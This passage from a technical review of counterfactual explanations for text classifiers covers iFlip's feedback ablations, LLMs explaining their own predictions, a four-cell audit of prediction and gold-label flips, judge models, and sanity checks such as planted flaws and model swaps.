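The loop can also discard an informative edit. In one inference problem, the first sentence describes a small girl pushing a pink scooter over grass, and the second says that she is outside. BERT predicted neutral, meaning that the first sentence neither implies nor rules out the second, and the target was contradiction. The language model edited the first sentence so that the girl was "inside playing with a pink scooter", which contradicts the second. BERT still predicted neutral, so the loop continued. Three rounds later, the girl was "indoors riding a pink scooter", and BERT labelled this as implying that she was outside.

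A reader would have accepted the first draft as a contradiction. That draft is a more useful test item than the last version, because it shows that BERT can fail to distinguish inside from outside. iFlip treated it as a failure that needed correcting. The last version counts as a flip in the reported rate, even though BERT's answer is the opposite of the correct one.

### How much the classifier guides the rewriting

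Natural-language feedback did better than any other single kind of feedback in most of these tests, but little of it comes from the classifier. The language model writes a critique based on the original text and its label, the target label and the current draft, without the classifier's label or score for that draft. It then uses the critique to rewrite the draft.

Every classifier that gives the original the same label would therefore lead to the same series of drafts, apart from random variation. The choice of classifier affects only when the loop stops. With one draft and up to five rewrites, the loop can succeed at any of six points or not at all, so its seven possible outcomes give at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of information about the classifier per text. In effect, iFlip with natural-language feedback generates candidates one at a time and returns the first that passes, much as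 Nguyen and colleagues generate a batch and choose the closest.

Wang and colleagues tested the other kinds of feedback by removing them or replacing them with useless information. They ran these tests only with OLMo2-7B, their smallest language model. The table gives prediction flip rates when SHAP was used to rank words by importance.

| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | Inference, first sentence edited | Inference, second sentence edited |
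|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Randomly chosen words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Least important words | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.2% | 78.0% |
| Most important words | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| Confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| Natural language | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

Random words did better than the most important words in three of the four columns. Natural-language feedback did slightly worse than no feedback on news and on the second sentence of inference problems. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but random words raised the flip rate by 16 points when the first sentence was edited, which is hard to attribute to chance. A likely reason is that any new list of words makes the language model try something different, and more varied drafts are more likely to include a flip.

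Across four attribution methods and the four columns, using the most important words worked better than using the least important ones in 9 of 16 comparisons, worse in 6 and equally well in one. Wang and colleagues describe this advantage as consistent. The average gain was about 1%, though the edits were also 11% smaller. The best evidence of real guidance is that using the classifier's confidence raised the flip rate from 77.8% to 82.6% in the last column, where using random words lowered it.

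Another experiment separates the effect of the feedback from that of the stopping rule. LLaMA3.3-70B edited news articles to explain RoBERTa's predictions, but in some runs BERT was used for the feedback, the stopping check, or both. The last two columns show how often the edits flipped RoBERTa's prediction.

| Source of feedback | Model that checks the drafts | Flipped, confidence feedback | Flipped, important words |
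|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 80.4% | 79.4% |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 88.0% | 88.5% |

Feedback from the wrong classifier worked as well as feedback from the right one, but using the right classifier for the checks added about ten points. The table suggests that early stopping fits the edits to whichever classifier does the checking, which is desirable in an explanation. Wang and colleagues conclude instead that early stopping helps edits to work on other classifiers.

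Removing the stopping rule lowered the flip rate on news from 73.5% to 54.8% with natural-language feedback from OLMo2-7B, because later rewrites undid earlier successes. In one inference problem, a man makes designs in the dirt, and an edit had him cleaning a carpet indoors, which BERT correctly labelled a contradiction. The language model kept editing and added a second man who was outside making designs in the dirt, and the prediction returned to neutral.

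The critique seems to add more reasoning about the task. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for shorter critiques, the flip rate for edits to the second sentence of inference problems fell from 75.4% to 42.2%. Careless edits fail most easily on inference, where they must change the relation between two sentences, so a longer critique probably helps the language model write an edit with the right gold label.

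The user study also favours edits that change the gold label. Three people rated edits of ten news articles by iFlip, FIZLE and the word-list method from Nguyen and colleagues. On a scale from 1 to 6, iFlip averaged 5.13 for overall satisfaction, compared with 2.93 for FIZLE and 2.67 for the word-list method. Three raters and ten articles are too few for a precise comparison, and edits that failed to flip the prediction were bound to score badly as explanations.

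Under the instructions, a counterfactual has to change the predicted label, not the true one, but raters must give a low score for completeness if the topic has not really changed. In the example provided, a report of lower profits "this quarter" becomes a report of lower profits "this sports quarter", and the model's prediction changes from Business to Sports. This edit would be an excellent explanation for debugging because it shows that one misplaced word outweighs the rest of the sentence, but raters were told to give it 1 or 2 out of 6.

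### Models that explain their own predictions

A language model can also be the classifier, and researchers can ask it to edit an input so that its own prediction changes. Because the same model writes the edit and makes the prediction, it contains the information about the decision boundary, but it may not be able to use that information to write the edit.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, revised the question to make its answer a given target, and then answered the revised question in a new conversation. On short film reviews, the four larger models reached the target label in 92% to 99% of cases. On arithmetic word problems, no model reached the target number in more than 13% of cases.

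In one of these problems, Ken puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the weight with gummy worms. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26 when asked separately to solve it. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have made 25 the correct answer.

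The edit thus changed both the gold label and the prediction, but to different numbers, and neither was the target. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues count only the model's prediction, 26, as evidence of failure. Following Jacovi and Goldberg, they argue that a test of faithfulness should leave out gold labels, because those reflect what people think the model should do. If the model had answered 25, the target, the edit would have been a valid explanation even though the arithmetic was wrong.

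The test must use a new conversation because the earlier exchange contains the target number, which a model can repeat without solving the revised problem. When the earlier exchange remained in the context, the Llama model's success rate on arithmetic rose from 13% to 61%, and Mistral Small's rose from 0% to 86%.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* adds a measure of how far each edit overshoots. The researchers used tables with so few features that they could ask the model about every possible input. For income, these were all 1,920 combinations of age and education. They therefore knew the closest input that would change the model's answer, and could calculate

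excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x* is that closest input. They scaled the distances so that the opposite extremes of the dataset are 1 apart.

They tested seven models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, nearly every edit changed the prediction, but the edits were far larger than necessary. The excess distance for o3 was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked to change a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) 46% of the time. Such a house is so clearly expensive that the edit changes the prediction but reveals almost nothing about where o3's threshold lies.

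When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, the models changed too little. On the income dataset, the average share of edits that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. The successful edits were very close to the decision boundary, partly because small edits succeed mainly when the original is already close to it. No model found the closest counterfactual for more than 32% of the inputs in any dataset.

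The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The models could calculate the distances, so the meaning of "smallest" was not the problem. Random variation in the predictions didn't explain the results either. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits still failed under every wording. The remaining explanation is that the models could not predict their own answers. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the much stronger ones that have since replaced them.

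Checking several candidates in new conversations, as Nguyen and colleagues do for other classifiers, would probably produce smaller edits that still work. But the explanation would then come from observing the model's behaviour and depend much less on the model's ability to describe itself.

### Size, rationales and human evidence

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on inference problems with two possible answers. The share of a model's edits that flipped its own prediction rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

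Most of that rise comes from the smaller models. On film reviews with a plain prompt, the rate for Llama rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion. At 12 points per doubling, the slightly more than three doublings from 8 to 70 billion would add 37 points, but the rate rose by only 2.5. This helps reconcile the result with *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, which found no clear relationship between general ability and success at minimal edits. Very small models often can't write a working edit, while larger ones can do so without necessarily being able to locate their own decision boundary.

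Dehghanighobadi and colleagues compared larger and smaller models of the same family. With a plain prompt, the larger model produced valid edits more often in 12 of 18 comparisons, less often in 5 and equally often in one. They nevertheless state in their preprint that smaller models produced valid edits more often.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured the share of a model's changes that fall inside passages annotators had marked as supporting the correct answer. This share rose with model size, and larger models also flipped more of their own predictions. This fits the earlier finding that the two requirements conflict less as a model's predictions approach the gold label.

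Changing the prompt affected the measures differently. In the rationale-guided version, which follows FIZLE's two steps, the model first lists the words behind its prediction and then edits only those. The table shows the results for the three largest Qwen models on film reviews. Closeness is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text.

| Model and prompt | Predictions flipped | Changes inside human evidence | Closeness to the original |
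|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, plain | 80.9% | 40.1% | 0.805 |
| Qwen 14B, rationale first | 73.9% | 44.7% | 0.816 |
| Qwen 32B, plain | 92.0% | 42.5% | 0.742 |
| Qwen 32B, rationale first | 82.4% | 60.2% | 0.897 |
| Qwen 72B, plain | 94.0% | 54.3% | 0.780 |
| Qwen 72B, rationale first | 82.9% | 59.8% | 0.887 |

Here the conflict appears within a single model. The words the model lists are the ones a person would give as reasons, so restricting the edit to them makes the explanation look more sensible. But the prediction also depends on other parts of the review, so restricted edits change it less often. A user who saw only the edits would probably trust the restricted ones more, although they are less reliable evidence of what the model does.

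Asking for a rationale lowered faithfulness less consistently than Kalyvas and colleagues suggest. They compared three prompts in 20 combinations of model and task. In 13 of these, asking for a rationale led to fewer flips than keeping the original prediction in the conversation. It led to fewer flips than the plain prompt in only 9, and its average flip rate was slightly higher than the plain prompt's, at 63% against 62%. The drop was most consistent in the three largest Qwen models, where the flip rate fell on both tasks.

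Edit size may also explain part of the drop. For the 32B and 72B models, asking for a rationale made the edits much smaller, and smaller edits flip fewer predictions regardless of which part of the text they change. The 14B model is better evidence, because its flip rate fell by seven points while the size of its edits hardly changed.

A model can change the words that people marked as evidence without changing the gold label. For example, if it replaces "dull" with "boring", the review is still negative. To show that the gold label changed more often while the prediction changed less, Kalyvas and colleagues would have needed people to label the edited reviews.

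## Checking both labels and the tie to the model

Most studies that report prediction flips didn't have people label the edited texts, so they can't show how often the gold label changed. An audit can measure this by recording the predicted label and the gold label for every edit.

### A four-cell audit

The audit starts with a random sample of inputs, including those for which the method found no working edit. Leaving out the failures would raise the prediction flip rate.

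1. Run the explained model on every original and every edit. If the model is a language model, give it each text in a new conversation.
2. Mix the edits with some unedited originals and have at least two people label each text. They should not know the model's predictions, the target labels or which texts are edits.
3. Let the labellers answer that a text has no clear label, and count those texts separately.
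4. Sort the remaining edits into the four cells, with a separate table for originals that the model had misclassified.

The unedited originals already have gold labels, so comparing the labellers' answers with these shows how reliable the labellers are. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* describes a quicker method, in which raters see the original and the edit together and say whether both should have the same label (yes, no or unsure). But this method doesn't record the new label, and a rater who sees what changed may expect the change to affect the label.

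Suppose an audit covers 200 edits of film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. The numbers are invented.

| | Prediction changes | Prediction stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold label changes** | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| **Gold label stays** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **Total** | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The prediction flip rate is 170/200 (85%), and the gold flip rate is 140/200 (70%). The joint rate, the share of edits that change both labels, is 120/200 (60%). With 200 edits, the margin of error on the joint rate is about 7 percentage points.

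The prediction flip rate p and the gold flip rate g do not determine the joint rate, which can be anywhere from p + g − 1 to the smaller of p and g. Here, that range is 55% to 70%.

In this audit, a flipped prediction was almost no evidence that the gold label had changed. The gold label changed in 71% of the edits that flipped the prediction and in 67% of those that did not. If all 200 edits were used for training with their target labels, 60 of the labels (30%) would be wrong. Keeping only the 170 edits that flipped the prediction would leave 50 wrong labels (29%), so this filter would barely lower the error rate.

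For a contrast set, the tester needs the 140 edits in the top row. The classifier labels 120 of them correctly, an accuracy of 86%.

A paper reporting only a "label flip rate" for this audit could give either 85% or 70%, because researchers use the name for both measures. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, McAleese and Keane, and Wang and colleagues in the iFlip paper count changes in the explained model's prediction. *Truth or Twist?*, a 2025 study of judge models, uses the gold label to define a measure with almost the same name.

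Suppose a second method changes both labels in 140 of its 200 edits and neither label in the other 60. All three of its rates are then 70%. Ranking the methods by prediction flip rate would put it below the first method (70% against 85%), even though it changes both labels more often (70% against 60%).

### When another model supplies the labels

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often use another model, the judge, to label the edits. But the judge may make the same mistakes as the explained model. In the invented audit, 50 edits changed only the prediction. If the judge wrongly finds that 30 of these also changed the true label, and is otherwise right, it will count 150 edits as changing both labels, for an apparent joint rate of 75%. If the explained model acts as its own judge, the two labels always agree, and every adversarial example counts as a success.

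The predictions have to come from the model being explained, because edits fitted to one classifier work less well on another, as the iFlip experiments with BERT and RoBERTa showed.

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) investigated which of 15 judge models best match people's labels, using datasets of news topics, short film reviews and sentence inference. The abstract in the conference proceedings mentions four generators, but the preprint gives results for five, all Qwen or Llama models. Each generator produced edits with FIZLE's guided prompt and with FLARE, a related method with three prompting steps. Ninety native English speakers labelled edits of 45 texts from each dataset.

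Some judges were the generator itself or another model from its family. Others were distilled, meaning they had the generator's architecture and were trained further on a stronger model's output. Independent judges came from a different family, and some had been fine-tuned (trained further) on the dataset in question.

The table shows the share of edits that each judge considered to have a new label when Qwen2.5-14B wrote them with FIZLE.

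| Judge | Relationship to the generator | News topics | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 84% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Same model | 58% | 93% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same family | 69% | 98% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 64% | 96% | 91% |
| BERT | Independent, fine-tuned | 27% | 87% | 73% |
| RoBERTa | Independent, fine-tuned | 27% | 87% | 58% |
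| Phi4-14B | Independent, not fine-tuned | 71% | 93% | 87% |
| Mistral-Large | Independent, not fine-tuned | 62% | 93% | 82% |

Across all the experiments, independent judges without fine-tuning did best. They were the closest to people 2.17 times as often as they were the furthest away. The ratio was 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for fine-tuned ones. A judge's accuracy on ordinary texts was a poor guide to how close it would be to people on edited ones. BERT scored 95% on unedited news and Phi4 only 80%, but Phi4 was much closer to people on the edited news in the table.

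However, independent judges didn't always match people well. When FLARE edited inference problems, Mistral-Large differed from people more than any other judge did, for all five generators. Even the best judges differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average, which would be about 46 edits in an audit of 200. Wang and colleagues conclude that people still need to help check the labels.

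As the four cells show, the comparison matches overall rates rather than individual edits, so opposite mistakes can cancel out. A judge that wrongly reports 40 changes and misses 40 others gives exactly the right flip rate but the wrong label for 80 edits.

The measure also compares the judge's label for the edit with the gold label of the original. If the judge would have mislabelled the original, the measure can count a flip when nothing has changed. Llama3-8B scores only about 51% on unedited inference problems, so with it as the judge, the measure would count flips for roughly half of them.

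There are also reasons to doubt the human labels. Random answers would have differed from the original labels for 75% of news articles, 50% of film reviews and 67% of inference problems. The actual flip rates averaged 75%, 58% and 100%. The labellers were not just guessing, because their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But it is hard to believe that the label changed in all 450 edited inference problems, especially as some of the edits came from models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

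Human labels for some unedited texts would have helped to settle the matter, but the labellers saw only edits. They may also have been confused by the instructions, which described the task as a study of how people simulate a model's behaviour. It is also unclear how many people labelled each edit. According to the preprint, at least two did, but 90 people labelling 15 edits each would give only one label for each of the 1,350 edits. The gap of 22.78 points therefore probably includes mistakes by people as well as by judges.

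One edited news story shows why some texts need a "no clear label" option. The original reports that the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson struck out 14 batters in a win over the New York Mets. Llama3-70B changed the batters to "deals", the innings to "quarters" and the National League to the "National Exchange". A DeepSeek judge identified Johnson as a pitcher but still labelled the text business. The edited story is still mostly about a baseball game, but parts no longer make sense, and careful readers could disagree about its topic.

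Wang and colleagues also report that judges whose results are closer to people's provide better labels for training data, but their experiments support this only weakly. They trained BERT on 500 original texts per dataset, with and without edits labelled by each judge. Adding the edits usually improved accuracy on ordinary test data, from 76.6% to as much as 88.1% on news. But the best labels for news generally came from the fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa judges, whose results were usually the furthest from people's on that dataset. On the news edits that people had labelled, all 35 combinations of generator and judge did worse than training without edits, which scored 30.7%.

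A judge is more useful if people check a sample of its decisions. Suppose it reports a changed gold label for a share J of the edits. People confirm a share a of a random sample of these, and find a change in a share b of a sample of the rest. The estimated gold flip rate is then

Ja + (1 − J)b

With J = 75%, a = 80% and b = 20%, the estimate is 65%. Doing this calculation separately for edits that flipped the prediction and edits that did not gives estimates for all four cells.

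*UNMASK* describes a similar division of labour. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and Qwen3-32B, a model from another family, checked that each had kept its gold label. On 1,350 inference problems from a collection chosen for disagreement among annotators, Qwen3-32B matched the majority's answer 80.3% of the time. Only the human audit could show that the edits it accepted were more reliable than that score suggests. The audit found that 94 of 100 had kept their label.

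### When measures and readers disagree

Other automatic measures need checking against human judgments. In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) compared three generators on sentences from the US Federal Reserve's policy communications. A RoBERTa-large classifier had labelled each sentence hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral.

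The generators were Polyjuice, RELITC and PPLM, which steers a language model's internal state towards a target class. Each produced up to five edits per sentence, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score for the target label, or a random one if none succeeded. Native English speakers rated the fluency of edits to 100 sentences from 1 to 5, giving 1,500 ratings. Central bank employees rated both fluency and plausibility, but for only five samples.

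| Generator | Predictions flipped to the target | Edit size | Perplexity | Measured implausibility | Fluency, non-experts | Plausibility, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 51% | 0.69 | 37 | 32.2 | 2.86 | 1.83 |
| Polyjuice | 34% | 0.31 | 91 | 33.6 | 3.40 | 2.45 |
| RELITC | 74% | 0.14 | 101 | 33.3 | 3.43 | 2.12 |

Researchers often measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a text a high probability. PPLM had by far the lowest perplexity, but non-experts rated its text the least fluent, and experts complained that its sentences were often unfinished.

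The implausibility measure ranked the generators in exactly the opposite order to the experts. The differences in the measure are small, and five samples are too few to establish a ranking, but the measure is also flawed in principle. It is the average distance between an edit and real sentences of the target class, calculated from the internal representation of the classifier being explained. An edit that exploits a quirk of the classifier may score as plausible because the classifier represents it much like a real example.

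Edit size was a better guide to fluency. Smaller edits tended to be rated more fluent, with a correlation of −0.21 for non-experts and −0.56 for experts. The non-expert correlation explains only about 4% of the variation in ratings. No automatic measure correlated significantly with the experts' plausibility ratings.

According to the experts' comments, RELITC had learned financial vocabulary but sometimes used it wrongly or contradicted the rest of the sentence. Polyjuice often made irrelevant changes, yet its edits received the highest plausibility scores, perhaps because it used fewer technical terms. Dobiczek and colleagues suggest that a generator that avoids specialist words may be preferable in a specialist field.

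They also tried GPT-4o with examples from the original and target classes in the prompt. It flipped the most predictions and wrote seemingly plausible text, but made larger edits than RELITC. They note that such a generator can produce good text without helping anyone understand the classifier.

None of the reported measures is a gold flip rate. A sentence can be fluent and plausible while keeping its original policy stance, so these ratings cannot fill in the four cells. Many human evaluations have the same limitation. In *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, Fern and Pope (2021) had eight people rank edits by grammatical correctness. Edits by their method, CLOSS, ranked slightly better than those by a rival attack, with an average rank of 1.54 against 1.68. But a ranking by grammar cannot detect that CLOSS often changed one or two sentiment words in a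 film review while the rest of the text still supported the original label.

### Planting a flaw

Even a perfect score in the four-cell audit would not show that the edits explain the classifier. A language model can flip both labels of most film reviews by replacing praise with complaints, without any information about the classifier. Researchers can test whether edits explain a classifier by giving it a known flaw and checking whether the edits reveal that flaw.

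Ross and colleagues published such a test for MiCE, in which 17.2% of the edits contained the phrase they had planted next to correct answers. Interpreting that figure requires three further checks.

First, the classifier must have learned the flaw. Ross and colleagues could add the phrase before wrong answers in new passages and count how often the classifier chose those answers. Without this check, a low rate in the edits could mean either that MiCE missed the flaw or that the classifier never learned it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), which tests other explanation methods, measures how strongly each deliberately flawed model relies on the planted signal before testing whether explanations reveal it.

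The second check is to run the same editor with the clean classifier, for which Ross and colleagues give no figure. The 2022 paper has a comparable control, called the false alarm measure, which compares explanations from normal and flawed models for the same inputs. If they look alike, the explanation would suggest a flaw in a model that doesn't have one. For MiCE, the relevant figure is

excess rate = share of edits with the phrase for the flawed classifier − share for the clean one

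If the clean classifier's share were 2%, the excess would be 15.2 percentage points, and most occurrences of the phrase would be due to the flaw. If it were 16%, the excess would be only 1.2 points, and the editor would probably be repeating a phrase from its own training data. Training the editor on clean passages would remove this source of false alarms, but the editor might then never write the phrase.

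Finally, the phrase must be what changed the prediction. MiCE's edits often contain several changes, so another change in the same edit could be responsible. Deleting only the phrase from each edit and running the classifier again would show how often the original prediction returns.

The four-cell audit should not penalize an edit that exposes a planted flaw without changing the gold label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier that detects smiles. One edit adds a smile, while another leaves the face alone and makes a watermark more visible. The paper calls the second edit a "false" counterfactual, but that edit suggests the classifier may be relying on the watermark.

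Harmless rewordings are another useful control, because an unstable classifier may change its prediction after almost any edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes comparing the effect of a targeted change, such as swapping a patient's gender, with the effect of changes that should not matter. In simulations without a real effect, the test gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average. It also detected an obvious effect when the question was whether the patient was male. An audit of counterfactuals could use paraphrases of similar size as the comparison. If the paraphrases flipped 15% of predictions, a flip after a counterfactual edit would be weaker evidence that the edit's particular words mattered.

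### Swapping the model

If edits explain a model, they should change when a model that behaves differently replaces it. A swap test would replace only the explained model, keep the original texts, target labels, generator and settings the same, and compare the edits.

Two runs with the same model can also produce different edits, so the test needs to allow for random variation. One possible measure is

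dependence = average distance between edits for different models − average distance between repeated edits for the same model

Suppose the edits from repeated runs on one model differ by 0.30 on average. If the edits for two models differ by 0.31, changing the model has had almost no effect. If they differ by 0.50, the edits clearly depend on the model.

When two classifiers gave the original the same label, FIZLE would fail this test because its prompt would be the same for both, but MiCE could still pass.

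The models being compared need to behave differently around the input, since otherwise their counterfactuals should be similar even if the search is guided by the model. In the two-feature example, the nearest crossing from (1, 0) is at (0.8, −0.4) for the model that predicts the sign of x₁ + 2x₂, and at (0, 0) for a model that predicts the sign of x₁ alone. A search guided by the model should find both crossings, while an editor that targets only the gold label would move to about (0, 0) each time. For text, a clean classifier and one with a planted flaw would work well, because the researchers know how they differ.

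This full swap test is still a proposal for text counterfactuals, though several published experiments come close. The iFlip experiments swapped BERT and RoBERTa but compared flip rates rather than edits. Väth and colleagues ran an image method on seven classifiers.

*UNMASK* compares BERT and RoBERTa by testing whether they rely on the same ten surface features of inference problems, such as negation or words shared by both sentences. Removing a feature while keeping the gold label confirmed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One feature was strongly associated with a label in the data (odds ratio 10), but neither model relied on it. Good counterfactuals should therefore reveal differences between the models, although the experiment didn't test whether a search for counterfactuals would find them.

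As a control, the same procedure searched two sentiment classifiers for irrelevant features and confirmed none of the 13 candidates it could test. Most candidates were sentiment words, which help determine the gold label, so a procedure that preserves the label should not identify them as flaws.

Researchers have used similar tests for longer on feature attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a check by Adebayo and colleagues that replaces a model's weights with random values. If the importance scores hardly change, they cannot be explaining what the model learned. Two image methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this check. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because scores can change with the model and still be uninformative.

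*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail the check for reasons other than ignoring the model, and cites evidence that results depend on the task. A swap test for counterfactuals should therefore cover several tasks and pairs of models.

Advice to a rejected loan applicant should still work if the bank updates its model. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) calls a counterfactual δ-robust if a model drawn at random from a set of permitted changes gives it the same label with probability at least δ. A counterfactual can meet this standard even if a new search on the changed model would return a different one. Robustness conflicts with the tie to the model only when a method seeks edits that work on every plausible model, since such edits reveal little about any one of them.

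The table lists problems that these checks can reveal.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Many edits change only the prediction | The search stops as soon as the model changes its answer | Keep the edits for debugging, but have people label them before any use in training |
| Many edits change only the gold label | The generator follows the meaning of the text, and the model misses the change | Keep the edits as test items, and use the model to guide the search for explanations |
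| Both labels change, but to different classes | The method counts any new prediction as a success | Require the target label, and report these edits separately |
| People disagree about an edit's label | The edit is contradictory, or the instructions are unclear | Allow "no clear label", and check the labellers on unedited texts |
| A judge finds almost no edits that change only the prediction | The judge shares the explained model's training data or shortcuts | Use an independent judge, and have people check a sample from every cell |
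| A judge matches people's flip rate but not their individual labels | Opposite mistakes cancel out | Compare the labels edit by edit |
| Perplexity is low, but readers dislike the edits | Common wording hides unfinished or incorrect sentences | Ask readers who know the subject |
| No edit contains the planted flaw | The model didn't learn it, or the generator never proposes it | Test the model on the flaw directly, then inspect the generator's candidates |
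| The planted flaw appears just as often with a clean model | The generator learned it from its own training data | Train the generator on clean data, and report the excess rate |
| The edits stay the same after a model swap | The generator ignores the model, or the two models behave alike | Repeat the test with models that are known to differ |
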